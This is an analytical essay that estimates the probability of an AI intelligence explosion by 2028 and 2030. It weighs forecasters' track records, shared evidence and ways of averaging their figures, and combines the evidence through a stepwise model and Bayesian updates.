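In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to figures of this kind. Their target is the probability that AI causes human extinction, and their concern is with governments that use it to justify costly restrictions. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that each one fails here:

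1. Past cases can support a probability, as accident records do for car insurance. Extinction through AI has no comparable past cases.
2. A reliable theory can support one, as physics does for asteroid impacts. There is no such theory of AI's development.
3. Without cases or a theory, the number is a personal guess, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. Nobody has a record on questions like this one.

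Narayanan and Kapoor support the third point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second knows them too but never forecasts less than 1%, and so greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. Under the Brier rule, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be confident that the first forecaster would score better.

The first objection also applies to an intelligence explosion, as the tables above show. The second applies only in part. The standard model of research is a theory of how an explosion could happen, but nobody has measured r well enough to say whether it is above or below the threshold.

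The third is much weaker here, because the disagreement is mostly about probabilities well above one in a million. If the true chance of some kind of event is 5%, a few dozen cases would usually be enough for someone who says 5% to outscore someone who says 20%. There will never be a few dozen intelligence explosions, but forecasters can be tested on many related questions, such as when a model will reach a given score or how fast the ECI will rise. AI as Normal Technology accepts forecasts of AI milestones and agrees that skill at forecasting some milestones carries over to others. An explosion defined by the pace of progress has more in common with those milestones than extinction does.

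People who refuse to give a number still make a judgement about the probability. The essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader asked what justifies that confidence if forecasts are unreliable, since the uncertainty should count in both directions. Saying "unlikely" instead of giving a percentage is also a forecast, and readers may take the word to mean anything from 2% to 40%.

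Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand that forecasters explain where their numbers come from. A 7% probability of an intelligence explosion deserves no more trust than the reasons behind it, and nothing in this section justifies choosing 7% over 6%.

### Holding a range instead of a number

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to insist on a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin known to be fair, which has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, with a coin nobody has tested. Most people would give heads a 50% probability for either coin, but they have far more evidence for the fair one. Using a range can show this difference, by assigning exactly 50% to the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% to the untested one.

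Lohn (2026), who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes something similar for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to name one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that figure wouldn't show how much of your uncertainty comes from not having seen the other sides. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a disaster and how strong it is against one, and treating whatever is left over as ignorance.

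Applied to AI, the two questions would distinguish someone who gives 5% because they have good reasons to expect failure from someone who gives 5% because they have hardly any evidence. The second person should revise their estimate much faster when evidence appears.

A starting range has to exclude some probabilities. Someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 100% can never learn anything from evidence, because under Bayes's rule 0% stays at 0%, 100% stays at 100%, and every value in between remains possible.

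Ranges can also make decisions harder. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on the untested coin. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second reverses these outcomes. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, the expected value of each bet could be anything from −$10 to $15, so a person using that range has no clear reason to accept either and might turn down both. Elga first thought that no decision rule for ranges could forbid turning down both, but later acknowledged that one kind does. A practical compromise is to give a range to show how weak the evidence is, along with a central figure for making decisions.

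### The starting figures

This estimate assumes that an explosion requires full automation, which is slightly too strict. Automation then has to arrive by the end of 2029 to leave a full year before the 2030 deadline. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's formula gives a 0.8% chance of that if each year counts as a trial, and 14% if trials are measured by effort and effort triples every year. An explosion by the end of 2028 would require automation by the end of 2027, for which the formula gives 0.3% and 5%. Neither way of counting trials is clearly better, so reasonable central figures are 7% for the 2030 deadline and 2.5% for the 2028 one.

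The next step is to estimate the chance that an explosion follows at once. Earlier technologies that helped to build their successors suggest 3% to 20%, and full automation is a reason to go somewhat higher. This report uses 25%, which is a judgement, and anything from 10% to 50% would be defensible. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives a starting probability of about 2% for an explosion by the end of 2030 and 0.6% by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The range for 2030 is about 0.1% to 7%.

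AI-driven acceleration should have a higher starting probability because it doesn't require full automation. The growth rate of time horizons roughly doubled once in the seven or so years to 2025, though mainly because companies spent more on reinforcement learning. One doubling in seven years suggests a 37% chance of another by the end of 2029, which would leave a full year to measure it before the end of 2030. If AI itself were the main cause in a third of such cases, the starting probability would be about 12% by the end of 2030. The same method gives about 5% by the end of 2028.

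These figures already include the growth in chips and research staff, so news that a company has bought more chips should not raise them further. They do not yet include evidence about what agents can do or whether agents have made research faster. If that evidence were ten times as probable with an explosion on the way as without one, it would raise a starting figure from 0.1% to about 1%, from 2% to 17%, or from 7% to 43%.

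## Using other people's forecasts

Many people have studied what agents did in 2026 and published forecasts. Several put the probability of something that sounds much like an intelligence explosion at 30% or more, far above the starting figure of about 2%. Averaging these numbers without adjusting them would be a mistake, because most are for different events and deadlines from the ones considered here, and many of the forecasters changed their minds after reading the same report.

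### What the forecasters are predicting

The AI Futures Project is the most confident. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

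Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). This forecast is easy to confuse with two of his others. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees an unquantified "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* gives his probability of a disastrous outcome as 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can. That figure is about the outcome, so we can infer little from it about how fast AI will improve.

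The clearest disagreement over a single event is between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes the event as an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel predicting that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls this "superintelligence by 2030", though matching the best experts is a weaker claim than far surpassing them.

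The table also includes two forecasts from before the METR assessment. One is a simple model by Kwa that METR published in February 2026. The other is a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight AI forecasting experts | August 2025 | AI progress three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | none | 20% (median) |
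| Ten superforecasters | August 2025 | the same | none | 8% (median) |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | none stated | about 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown | above 50% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | none stated | a little below 50% |
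| Christiano | November 2026 | superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year | no slowing down | about 33% |
| Shlegeris | November 2026 | AI companies build superintelligence within a year | none stated | about 33% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | an explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | none stated | above 50% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | the same | none stated | about 20% |
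| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | none stated | expects it |

The forecasts here exclude two well-known reactions to METR's assessment because neither included a probability. Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she was describing where a trend leads without saying how much she trusts it. Ryan Greenblatt, according to Rodriguez, called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

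Erdil's other forecast shows why a median date is a poor substitute for a probability. He gives a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years, which readers wouldn't guess from his median date of 2040 for full automation. The two are consistent if he thinks today's methods will either succeed soon or stall for a long time.

### Surveys and interviews of wider groups

In their pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute came closest to asking about the pace of progress itself. The participants were ten superforecasters, who had shown unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site, and eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

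The main question was whether, before 2029, "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period as it did from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computing power used and the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

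An intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 would almost certainly pass this test, since ten years of progress in one year is more than six years of progress in two. To be consistent, participants could therefore give an explosion by that date a probability no higher than their answer to this question. In August 2025, that limit was 20% for the typical expert and 8% for the typical superforecaster.

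The survey also asked how various test results would change these answers. If AI did better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%. For a single forecaster, that change would imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median would barely move, from 20% to 20.5%. Neither group would change its forecasts much if AI beat people on day-long research tasks, since many participants already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still be much more doubtful.

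The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%, and the gap remained when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Someone can therefore expect a dramatic speed-up in AI and still expect the world to change slowly. But only 18 people took part, some seem to have understood the definitions differently, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

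Field and colleagues asked researchers for reasons instead of numbers. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven of the 25 through a literature search, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI ever faster until the process no longer needs people. This definition is closer to self-sustaining acceleration than to ten years of progress in one year.

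Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Someone can rank a risk among the most urgent while giving it a probability of 5%, so the 20 out of 25 should not be treated as an 80% probability when averaging forecasts.

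In 2016, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked conference authors about the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. These answers are ten years old, and they concern only what would follow automation, not when automation will happen. They show that researchers disagreed widely about this step long before AI agents were available.

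### Converting a date into a probability

Most of the forecasts in the table are about when AI will reach some ability, rather than how fast it will improve. Whether reaching that ability by then takes an explosion depends on how far away it was at the earlier pace. If superintelligence was 15 years away at the 2024-25 pace, reaching it within a year would require an explosion, but if it was four years away, a fourfold speed-up would be enough. So Christiano and Shlegeris could both be right about superintelligence in 2027 without an explosion in this sense.

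Converting the AI Futures Project's forecast for SAR into a probability of an explosion by the end of 2030 requires three added assumptions.

1. As in the starting probability, automation has to arrive by the end of 2029. The forecast says only that SAR is likely in 2027. Assume 60% for 2027, rising to 80% by the end of 2029.
2. Assume a 90% chance that full automation, which is slightly harder to reach than SAR, follows soon enough. The running total is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.
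3. Full automation has to produce ten years of progress in one year. With the 25% used for this step in the starting probability, the answer is 18%.

The AI Futures Project would surely use a higher figure in step 3. The *Takeoff Forecast* in AI 2027, the project's 2025 scenario, estimated that research on algorithms would go 25 times as fast once SAR existed. If algorithms account for 46% of progress, as Tadepalli assumes, and the rest continues at its old pace, AI would improve about 12 times as fast (0.46 × 25 + 0.54). That is just above the tenfold speed-up that counts as an explosion. With a multiplier of 20 instead of 25, the speed-up would fall slightly short.

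The fast phase also has to last. The *Takeoff Forecast* estimated that the next advance, to an AI vastly better than the best human researcher, would take human researchers 19 years, but with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. Someone who accepts these estimates might reasonably give step 3 about 65%, which makes the final answer 47%.

The same forecast for SAR therefore gives 18% or 47%, depending on what is assumed about a step the forecast doesn't cover. The first assumption matters much less, since lowering it from 80% to 65% would only reduce the 18% to about 15%. Both figures also assume no deliberate slowdown.

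### Track records in both directions

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 predictions about AI. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that he had been right about nearly everything up to then. Among his errors, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022, and he predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. This record is impressive for an essay written before ChatGPT existed, but the reviewer was volunteering for Kokotajlo's new project at the time.

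In that project's scenario, *AI 2027*, agents start an intelligence explosion in 2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. When the team later graded its predictions for 2025, it put progress at about 65% of what the scenario expected. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that this grade mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. Progress on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the people who use it, was only 17% of what the scenario expected. The uplift grade is more relevant because the feedback loop depends on uplift. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated uplift in early 2025, and that uplift reached roughly the estimated level late in the year. AI companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted figure and, according to one of the scenario's authors, has since overtaken it.

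The team then made the opposite mistake and guessed too low. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's assessment that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. They now think the real world is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Greenblatt also guessed too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

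The conclusion that these forecasts missed is only as certain as METR's figure. If Ord's lower figure is correct, AI itself accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, and Greenblatt's forecast was nearly right.

The team's dates have also swung back and forth. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved dates slightly earlier, and the November one moved them much earlier.

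Forecasters should change their forecasts when they get new evidence, but estimates that shift by years within twelve months can easily shift again. There is no reason to expect the next shift to be in the same direction, because a forecaster who could predict it would already have changed the estimate.

The November update supports its dates with several methods, which mostly put SAR between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One method runs the old model but keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's speed-up, and gets a median of February 2027. It therefore relies on the few simulations that had seemed least likely, from a model its makers now think was wrong. Another, based on a simple calculation by Davidson, assumes a software-driven explosion, so it can help estimate when one might come but not whether it will. A third extrapolates Anthropic's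 figures for how much of its research is automated. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the same figures and found that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027, so his result is not independent confirmation.

### Money, selection and friendship

Companies that need investors benefit when people expect rapid progress, and several people whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought this encouraged exaggeration. People outside the companies can also have a commercial interest. Jonas Vollmer, who worked on *AI 2027*, belongs to a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic. But commercial interest can't explain every view. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and wants the leading companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their secrets, which most shareholders would dislike.

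Selection bias is probably a bigger problem. People who think an intelligence explosion is absurd rarely spend years forecasting one, so any list of specialists will lean towards believers. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that "deep believers" leave universities for AI companies, where managers encourage discussion of self-improvement. One student said that raising the subject in a university can get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. But company staff also see unreleased models, so their views may partly reflect better information.

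The community is also small. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of METR's assessment during the project. The co-author declined, but METR says its updated policy would require someone in that position to withdraw. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest, since its parent company is suing OpenAI. None of this suggests dishonesty, but friends tend to read the same things and find the same arguments persuasive.

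Mother Jones also describes the November warnings as outliers within this community, where most people still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. The most alarming forecasts reach the public first, so forecasts collected from the news will lean towards short timelines.

### Many forecasts, one report

The November forecasts share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for their change, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris also changed their views because of it. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, says that hearing Christiano on a podcast gave him another reason to shorten his timelines. Someone who counted both men's views would count part of Christiano's evidence twice.

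Suppose four forecasters each start at 10%, read the same report with a likelihood ratio of 3, and arrive at 25%. A reader who also starts at 10% should arrive at 25%. If the reader treats the four forecasts as separate pieces of evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 81 and the reader arrives at 90%. With METR's report, the forecasters also could not check the redacted evidence.

The forecasts still contain some separate information. Christiano also relies on October's surge of AI results in mathematics, and argues that machine learning resembles mathematics closely enough to see similar gains. Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly after the METR report because he had already concluded that AI was speeding up research. His forecast therefore depends a little less on the report than the others do, though it draws on many of the same company announcements.

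A forecast can also predate relevant evidence. The AI Futures Project published its update eight days before OpenAI's November report, in which OpenAI found little change in the pace of its models. Someone using the update in December should ask whether the project would now give a lower figure.

### Averaging the numbers

Once the forecasts are in the same form, it makes sense to treat each group that shares evidence as one forecaster. Here are three rough figures for an explosion by the end of 2030 without a slowdown:

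- The AI Futures Project, with its own view of what follows automation: 47%, from the conversion above.
- Erdil: 15%. His 20% before 2029 becomes about 25% by the end of 2030 if his probability rises steadily towards 50% in 2040. Assume that 60% of the explosions he has in mind would fit ten years of progress into one.
- The superforecasters: 5%. Assume that the extra two years and the evidence of 2026 would raise their 8% for a threefold acceleration to 15%, and that one such acceleration in three would become an explosion.

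The ordinary mean is (47 + 15 + 5) / 3, or 22%. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which here is the cube root of their product. The odds are 0.89, 0.18 and 0.053, so their geometric mean is 0.20, which is a probability of 17%.

The mean is right for a reader who thinks that one of the three forecasters understands the matter but has no idea which. Averaging the odds makes more sense if each forecaster has seen part of the truth and added some error of their own, because evidence changes odds by multiplying them.

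The methods differ most when someone gives a tiny probability. If the superforecasters' figure were 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would fall only from 22% to 21%, but the average of the odds would fall from 17% to 5%. One very confident sceptic or believer can dominate the average of the odds. The pilot survey reported medians, which avoid this problem. The median here is Erdil's 15%, and it would still be 15% if the AI Futures Project said 99%.

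Some forecasters move an average further from 50% to account for the separate information each person has, but that makes little sense when the people have read the same report. A fair summary of these three views is 15% to 22%, which already reflects METR's assessment. Anyone who raises their own estimate because of that assessment, and again because of these forecasts, counts the same evidence twice.

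## Combining the evidence into one probability

One way to estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2030 is to list what has to happen, estimate the probability of each part, and multiply. The result is rough, but people who disagree about it can see which part they disagree on.

### Four steps and a side route

The main route has four inputs. Each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

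- a: AI research is fully automated by the end of 2029, which leaves a full year before the deadline.
- b: The feedback loop then sustains itself.
- c: Progress covers ten years' worth within one year, before the deadline and before it meets a limit.
- d: Nobody stops it.

A side route, e, covers explosions that begin before full automation, and those in which new chips make up for a loop too weak to sustain itself. The formula is

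probability = (a × b × c + e) × d

The part in brackets is the probability if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The table fills it in for three imaginary people.

| Input | Sceptic | Middle | Short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: full automation by the end of 2029 | 15% | 40% | 72% |
| b: the loop sustains itself | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| c: ten years' worth in one year | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| e: side route | 0.3% | 2% | 4% |
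| Result without a slowdown | 1.4% | 12% | 50% |
| d: nobody stops it | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Overall | 1% | 9% | 40% |

**Automation.** The sceptic's 15% is close to the 14% implied by the history of AI research if research effort triples every year. In effect, the sceptic thinks the agents of 2026 are about what that much effort should have produced. The short-timeline figure of 72% is converted from the forecast by Lifland and colleagues in the previous section.

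The middle figure reflects OpenAI's data, in which growth is fast at 50% success and much slower at 80%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the system it describes would work under human supervision, which is less than full automation. Mowshowitz expects something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, but says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if that didn't happen.

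The middle figure for a self-sustaining loop is 50%. Estimates of r, the returns to research, fall on both sides of the threshold for such a loop. In Tadepalli's simulations, both of his conditions for an explosion held 49% of the time, but he left out the computing power that experiments need. The 50% figure is based on the assumption that this omission roughly cancels out against ways better AI could help more than his model allows. The sceptic thinks plentiful AI labour can't make up for scarce computing power, as most estimates from the wider economy suggest. The short-timeline forecaster thinks it mostly can.

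**Ten years in one.** Davidson and Houlden's figures imply that about a third of the explosions that fit more than three years of progress into one also fit more than ten. They counted only software. New chips are a reason to go higher, so the middle figure is 50%. The sceptic expects retraining and temporary growth spurts to use up the available time. In the middle column, b × c is 25%, the same figure used for this stage in the starting probability. In the short-timeline column it is 64%, close to the 65% implied by the AI Futures Project's estimates.

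In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation. That has probably now happened at Anthropic, but a tenfold speed-up is much harder than a twofold one. If software accounts for 46% of progress and the rest continues at its old pace, software research has to go about 21 times as fast to make overall progress ten times as fast. If people still do 5% of the software research at their old speed, it can go at most 20 times as fast, which is just short of that. An intelligence explosion therefore probably can't begin long before full automation, unless extra AI work can replace much of what people do.

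The middle estimate includes a 20% chance that AI research will be nearly but not fully automated by the end of 2029, and another 20% chance that it will be fully automated but with a loop that can't sustain itself. If each situation has a 5% chance of leading to an explosion anyway, the combined chance of an explosion from the two is 2%.

**Nobody stops it.** The earlier estimate was a 35% chance of a deliberate slowdown by the end of 2030. If a slowdown cut the chance of an explosion by two-thirds, 77% of the original probability would remain. The middle column rounds this down to 75% because the early stages of an explosion would frighten people into acting. The short-timeline forecaster expects an explosion too soon for governments to react, while the sceptic thinks any explosion would come late, when governments have had more time to prepare.

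### Which input matters most

Suppose we start from the middle answer of 9% and change one input at a time.

| Input changed | With the sceptic's value | With the short-timeline value |
|---|---|---|
| a: full automation | 4% | 15% |
| b: self-sustaining loop | 6% | 14% |
| c: ten years' worth in one year | 5% | 14% |
| b and c together | 4% | 21% |

Changing d or e changes the final probability by at most 1.5 percentage points. The date of automation is the most important single input, but b and c together matter more. Someone who changes one of them will usually change the other, because both depend on how quickly ideas run out and how well AI labour can replace computing power. Most published forecasts are nevertheless about the date.

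An explosion by the end of 2028 requires automation by the end of 2027, which is before OpenAI's target for a supervised system. Reasonable values for a are then 2%, 10% and 54%. There is less room for delays, so c falls to 20%, 40% and 70%, and e to 0.05%, 0.5% and 3%. A slowdown is also less likely by then, so d is 85% in all three cases. The resulting probabilities are about 0.1%, 2% and 28%.

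The sceptic's and the short-timeline forecaster's estimates differ by a factor of nearly 200 for the earlier deadline, compared with 40 for the later one. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when an event happens, and a near deadline strengthens this effect.

### A second estimate, from the starting probability

Another way to estimate the probability is to use Bayes's rule to update the starting figure on three findings from 2026. The starting figure was 2% by the end of 2030 without a slowdown, or odds of 1 to 49. The probabilities below are judgements, and each takes the previous findings as given.

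The first piece of evidence is the agents' abilities. OpenAI reported in November that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. We would guess that the probability of agents being roughly this good by now is about 80% if an intelligence explosion is coming by 2030 and about 20% if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

METR's finding about Anthropic is harder to assess. Suppose it were certain that AI had doubled the company's pace. The probability of such a doubling might be 50% if an explosion is coming and 10% if it isn't, a ratio of 5. Surprise alone doesn't change this ratio. In Lifland and colleagues' August model, the probability of a speed-up about this large was less than 4%, but if sceptics would have given it 0.8%, the ratio is still 5.

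However, outsiders can see only METR's report, not the speed-up itself. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if AI had really caused one, and 12% of the time if it hadn't. The probability of the report is then:

- with an explosion coming: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 12% = 46%
- without one: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 12% = 19%

A 12% chance that the report is mistaken lowers the ratio from 5 to 2.4. If Anthropic had published the redacted evidence and outside experts had confirmed it, that chance might be 3%, and the ratio would be 3.9. The redactions therefore make the report weaker evidence for readers.

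*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives one reason to put the chance of a mistake as high as 12%. Progress at the industry's frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to nostalgebraist, this was a speed-up at OpenAI, and Anthropic didn't have one until late 2025. On this account, each company has sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credits agents with the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough then, and the second could be Anthropic getting the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

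Naam cites another reason for doubt. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that a large part of the speed-up seems to come from companies increasing their inputs, such as money, at a faster rate than before. They did not settle what share AI contributed.

METR's evidence about training compute partly answers both objections. Its claim about AI's share covers only the current acceleration, not its start in late 2025. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been exaggerating either, since METR thinks the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Someone who still finds nostalgebraist's explanation convincing might raise the chance of a mistaken report to 20%, which lowers the ratio to 1.9.

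The third finding is that OpenAI's models show no doubling. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so if agents can double a company's pace, we would expect some sign of it there. According to Lorica, METR's estimate for Anthropic falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

OpenAI's mostly flat record has one exception, which is how well its models predict unseen text before any later training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the published scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it used little test text. Given this mixed evidence, the probability of seeing a trend like OpenAI's might be 60% if an explosion is coming and 80% if it isn't, a ratio of 0.75.

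Multiplying the three ratios gives 4 × 2.4 × 0.75 = 7.2. This raises the odds from 1:49 to 7.2:49, a probability of 13%. Someone who took METR's doubling as certain and ignored OpenAI's trend would get 29%.

This is very close to the 12% from the stepwise method, but the agreement is weak evidence. The ratios are judgements, and anyone who has worked through the steps knows roughly what answer to expect. Doubling the ratio for agents' abilities from 4 to 8 would raise the result to 23%. The starting probability matters even more, since varying it from 0.1% to 7% moves the result from 0.7% to 35%.

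### Comparing the result with other forecasts

The three outside views in the previous section were 5%, 15% and 47%, and their average is 15% to 22%, depending on how they are averaged. The two estimates in this section, 12% and 13%, are slightly lower. Small changes to the inputs are enough to close the gap. For example, the stepwise method gives 17% with 50% for automation and 55% for each of the next two steps.

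There are reasons not to move all the way to the forecasts' simple average of 22%. The AI Futures Project accounts for 16 of those percentage points, and selection bias pushes published forecasts up. But some forecasters have inside information, so their forecasts still deserve some weight. A reasonable compromise is 15% assuming no slowdown, or about 11% after allowing for the possibility of one.

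The question in the title is also about whether the explosion would grow out of today's agents. If an explosion happens by 2030, there is perhaps a 90% chance that it would, because a different kind of AI would have so little time to replace them. That makes the final probability about 10%.

### Mistakes that change the answer

People often multiply the probabilities of steps as if the steps were independent. Suppose r is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, the loop has a 90% chance of sustaining itself and, if it does, an 80% chance of making ten years of progress in one. If r is low, the chances are 10% and 20%. Each step averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The correct probability of both steps is 37%, the average of 72% (if r is high) and 2% (if r is low). If the loop sustains itself, r is probably high, so the second step becomes 74% likely. The 50% for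 c in the middle column is meant to account for this dependence already. If someone had estimated it without assuming b, the middle result without a slowdown should be 17%, not 12%.

A claim can also seem improbable because someone has divided it into many steps. Twelve steps at 80% each multiply to 7%. Most people are reluctant to give a step 98%, even when the earlier steps make it almost certain, and a long chain usually leaves out other ways to reach the same result. A good test is to divide the opposite claim in the same way. "No explosion" also requires many conditions, such as no company automating research and nobody finding a way around the chip shortage. Twelve such conditions at 80% each would also give "no explosion" a probability of 7%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

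Evidence is especially easy to count twice when a number appears in several documents. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's documents for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 gave speed-ups of at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times, respectively. METR then calculated 1.9 times. These are successive estimates from largely the same data. If the whole series has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, it raises a probability of 2% to just under 5%. Applying that ratio three times, once for each estimate, raises it to 22%.

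Evidence that AI helps build AI falls far short of showing that an explosion has begun. By Kwa's simplest formulas, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code makes research about 1.8 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, researchers would have to be about 66 times as productive and write over 4,000 times as much code. That is 12 doublings of code, of which Anthropic has made three. The formulas would probably stop holding long before then, but they give a sense of how large the gap is.

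How bad an outcome would be should affect what we do about it, but not how likely we think it is. Suppose an explosion would cause $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution would prevent all of it. If the probability of an explosion is 9%, the precaution is worth up to $90 billion. An official who raises the probability to 40% because the damage is frightening counts the damage twice and would pay up to $400 billion. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they expect automated researchers in 2027, but someone who gives an explosion a 10% chance could also support a pause without changing that estimate. The opposite mistake is to lower a probability because the outcome sounds absurd or is unpleasant to think about.

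Finally, any model might be wrong, so forecasters should weight its output by their confidence in it. Suppose a forecaster started with 70% confidence in a model that gave this year's speed-up a 4% chance, and 30% confidence in a rival that gave it a 30% chance. After seeing the speed-up, they should have only 24% confidence in the first model and 76% in the rival. If the first model now gives automated research by the end of 2027 an 85% chance and the rival gives it a 20% chance, the forecaster's own probability should be about 35%.

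Lifland and colleagues avoid this mistake by publishing their overall forecasts separately from their models' results, which vary a good deal. For example, their filtered simulations give a median of February 2027, but the median is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026. Extending the trend in employees' self-reported productivity gives mid-2028.

### What range is defensible?

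The sceptic's 1% and the short-timeline forecaster's 40% each come from taking every input from one end of its range. Someone who finds the sceptic's inputs persuasive should still allow for being wrong. Giving 80% weight to the sceptic's column and 20% to the middle one produces a probability of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9%, or about 3%. The same weights on the short-timeline and middle columns give 34%. A careful person could therefore defend any probability from about 3% to 35% for an explosion by the end of 2030, allowing for a slowdown.

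Justifying a probability below 1% would require evidence that hardly anyone has now, such as a convincing measurement that AI labour can't replace computing power for experiments. The absence of any past intelligence explosion isn't enough, because the starting probability already accounts for it.

A figure above 50% would also need good evidence that the loop will soon sustain itself. Even if d is 80% and the side route adds 4%, each of the first three steps would have to be at least 84% likely, and Cunningham and colleagues' calculation suggests that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

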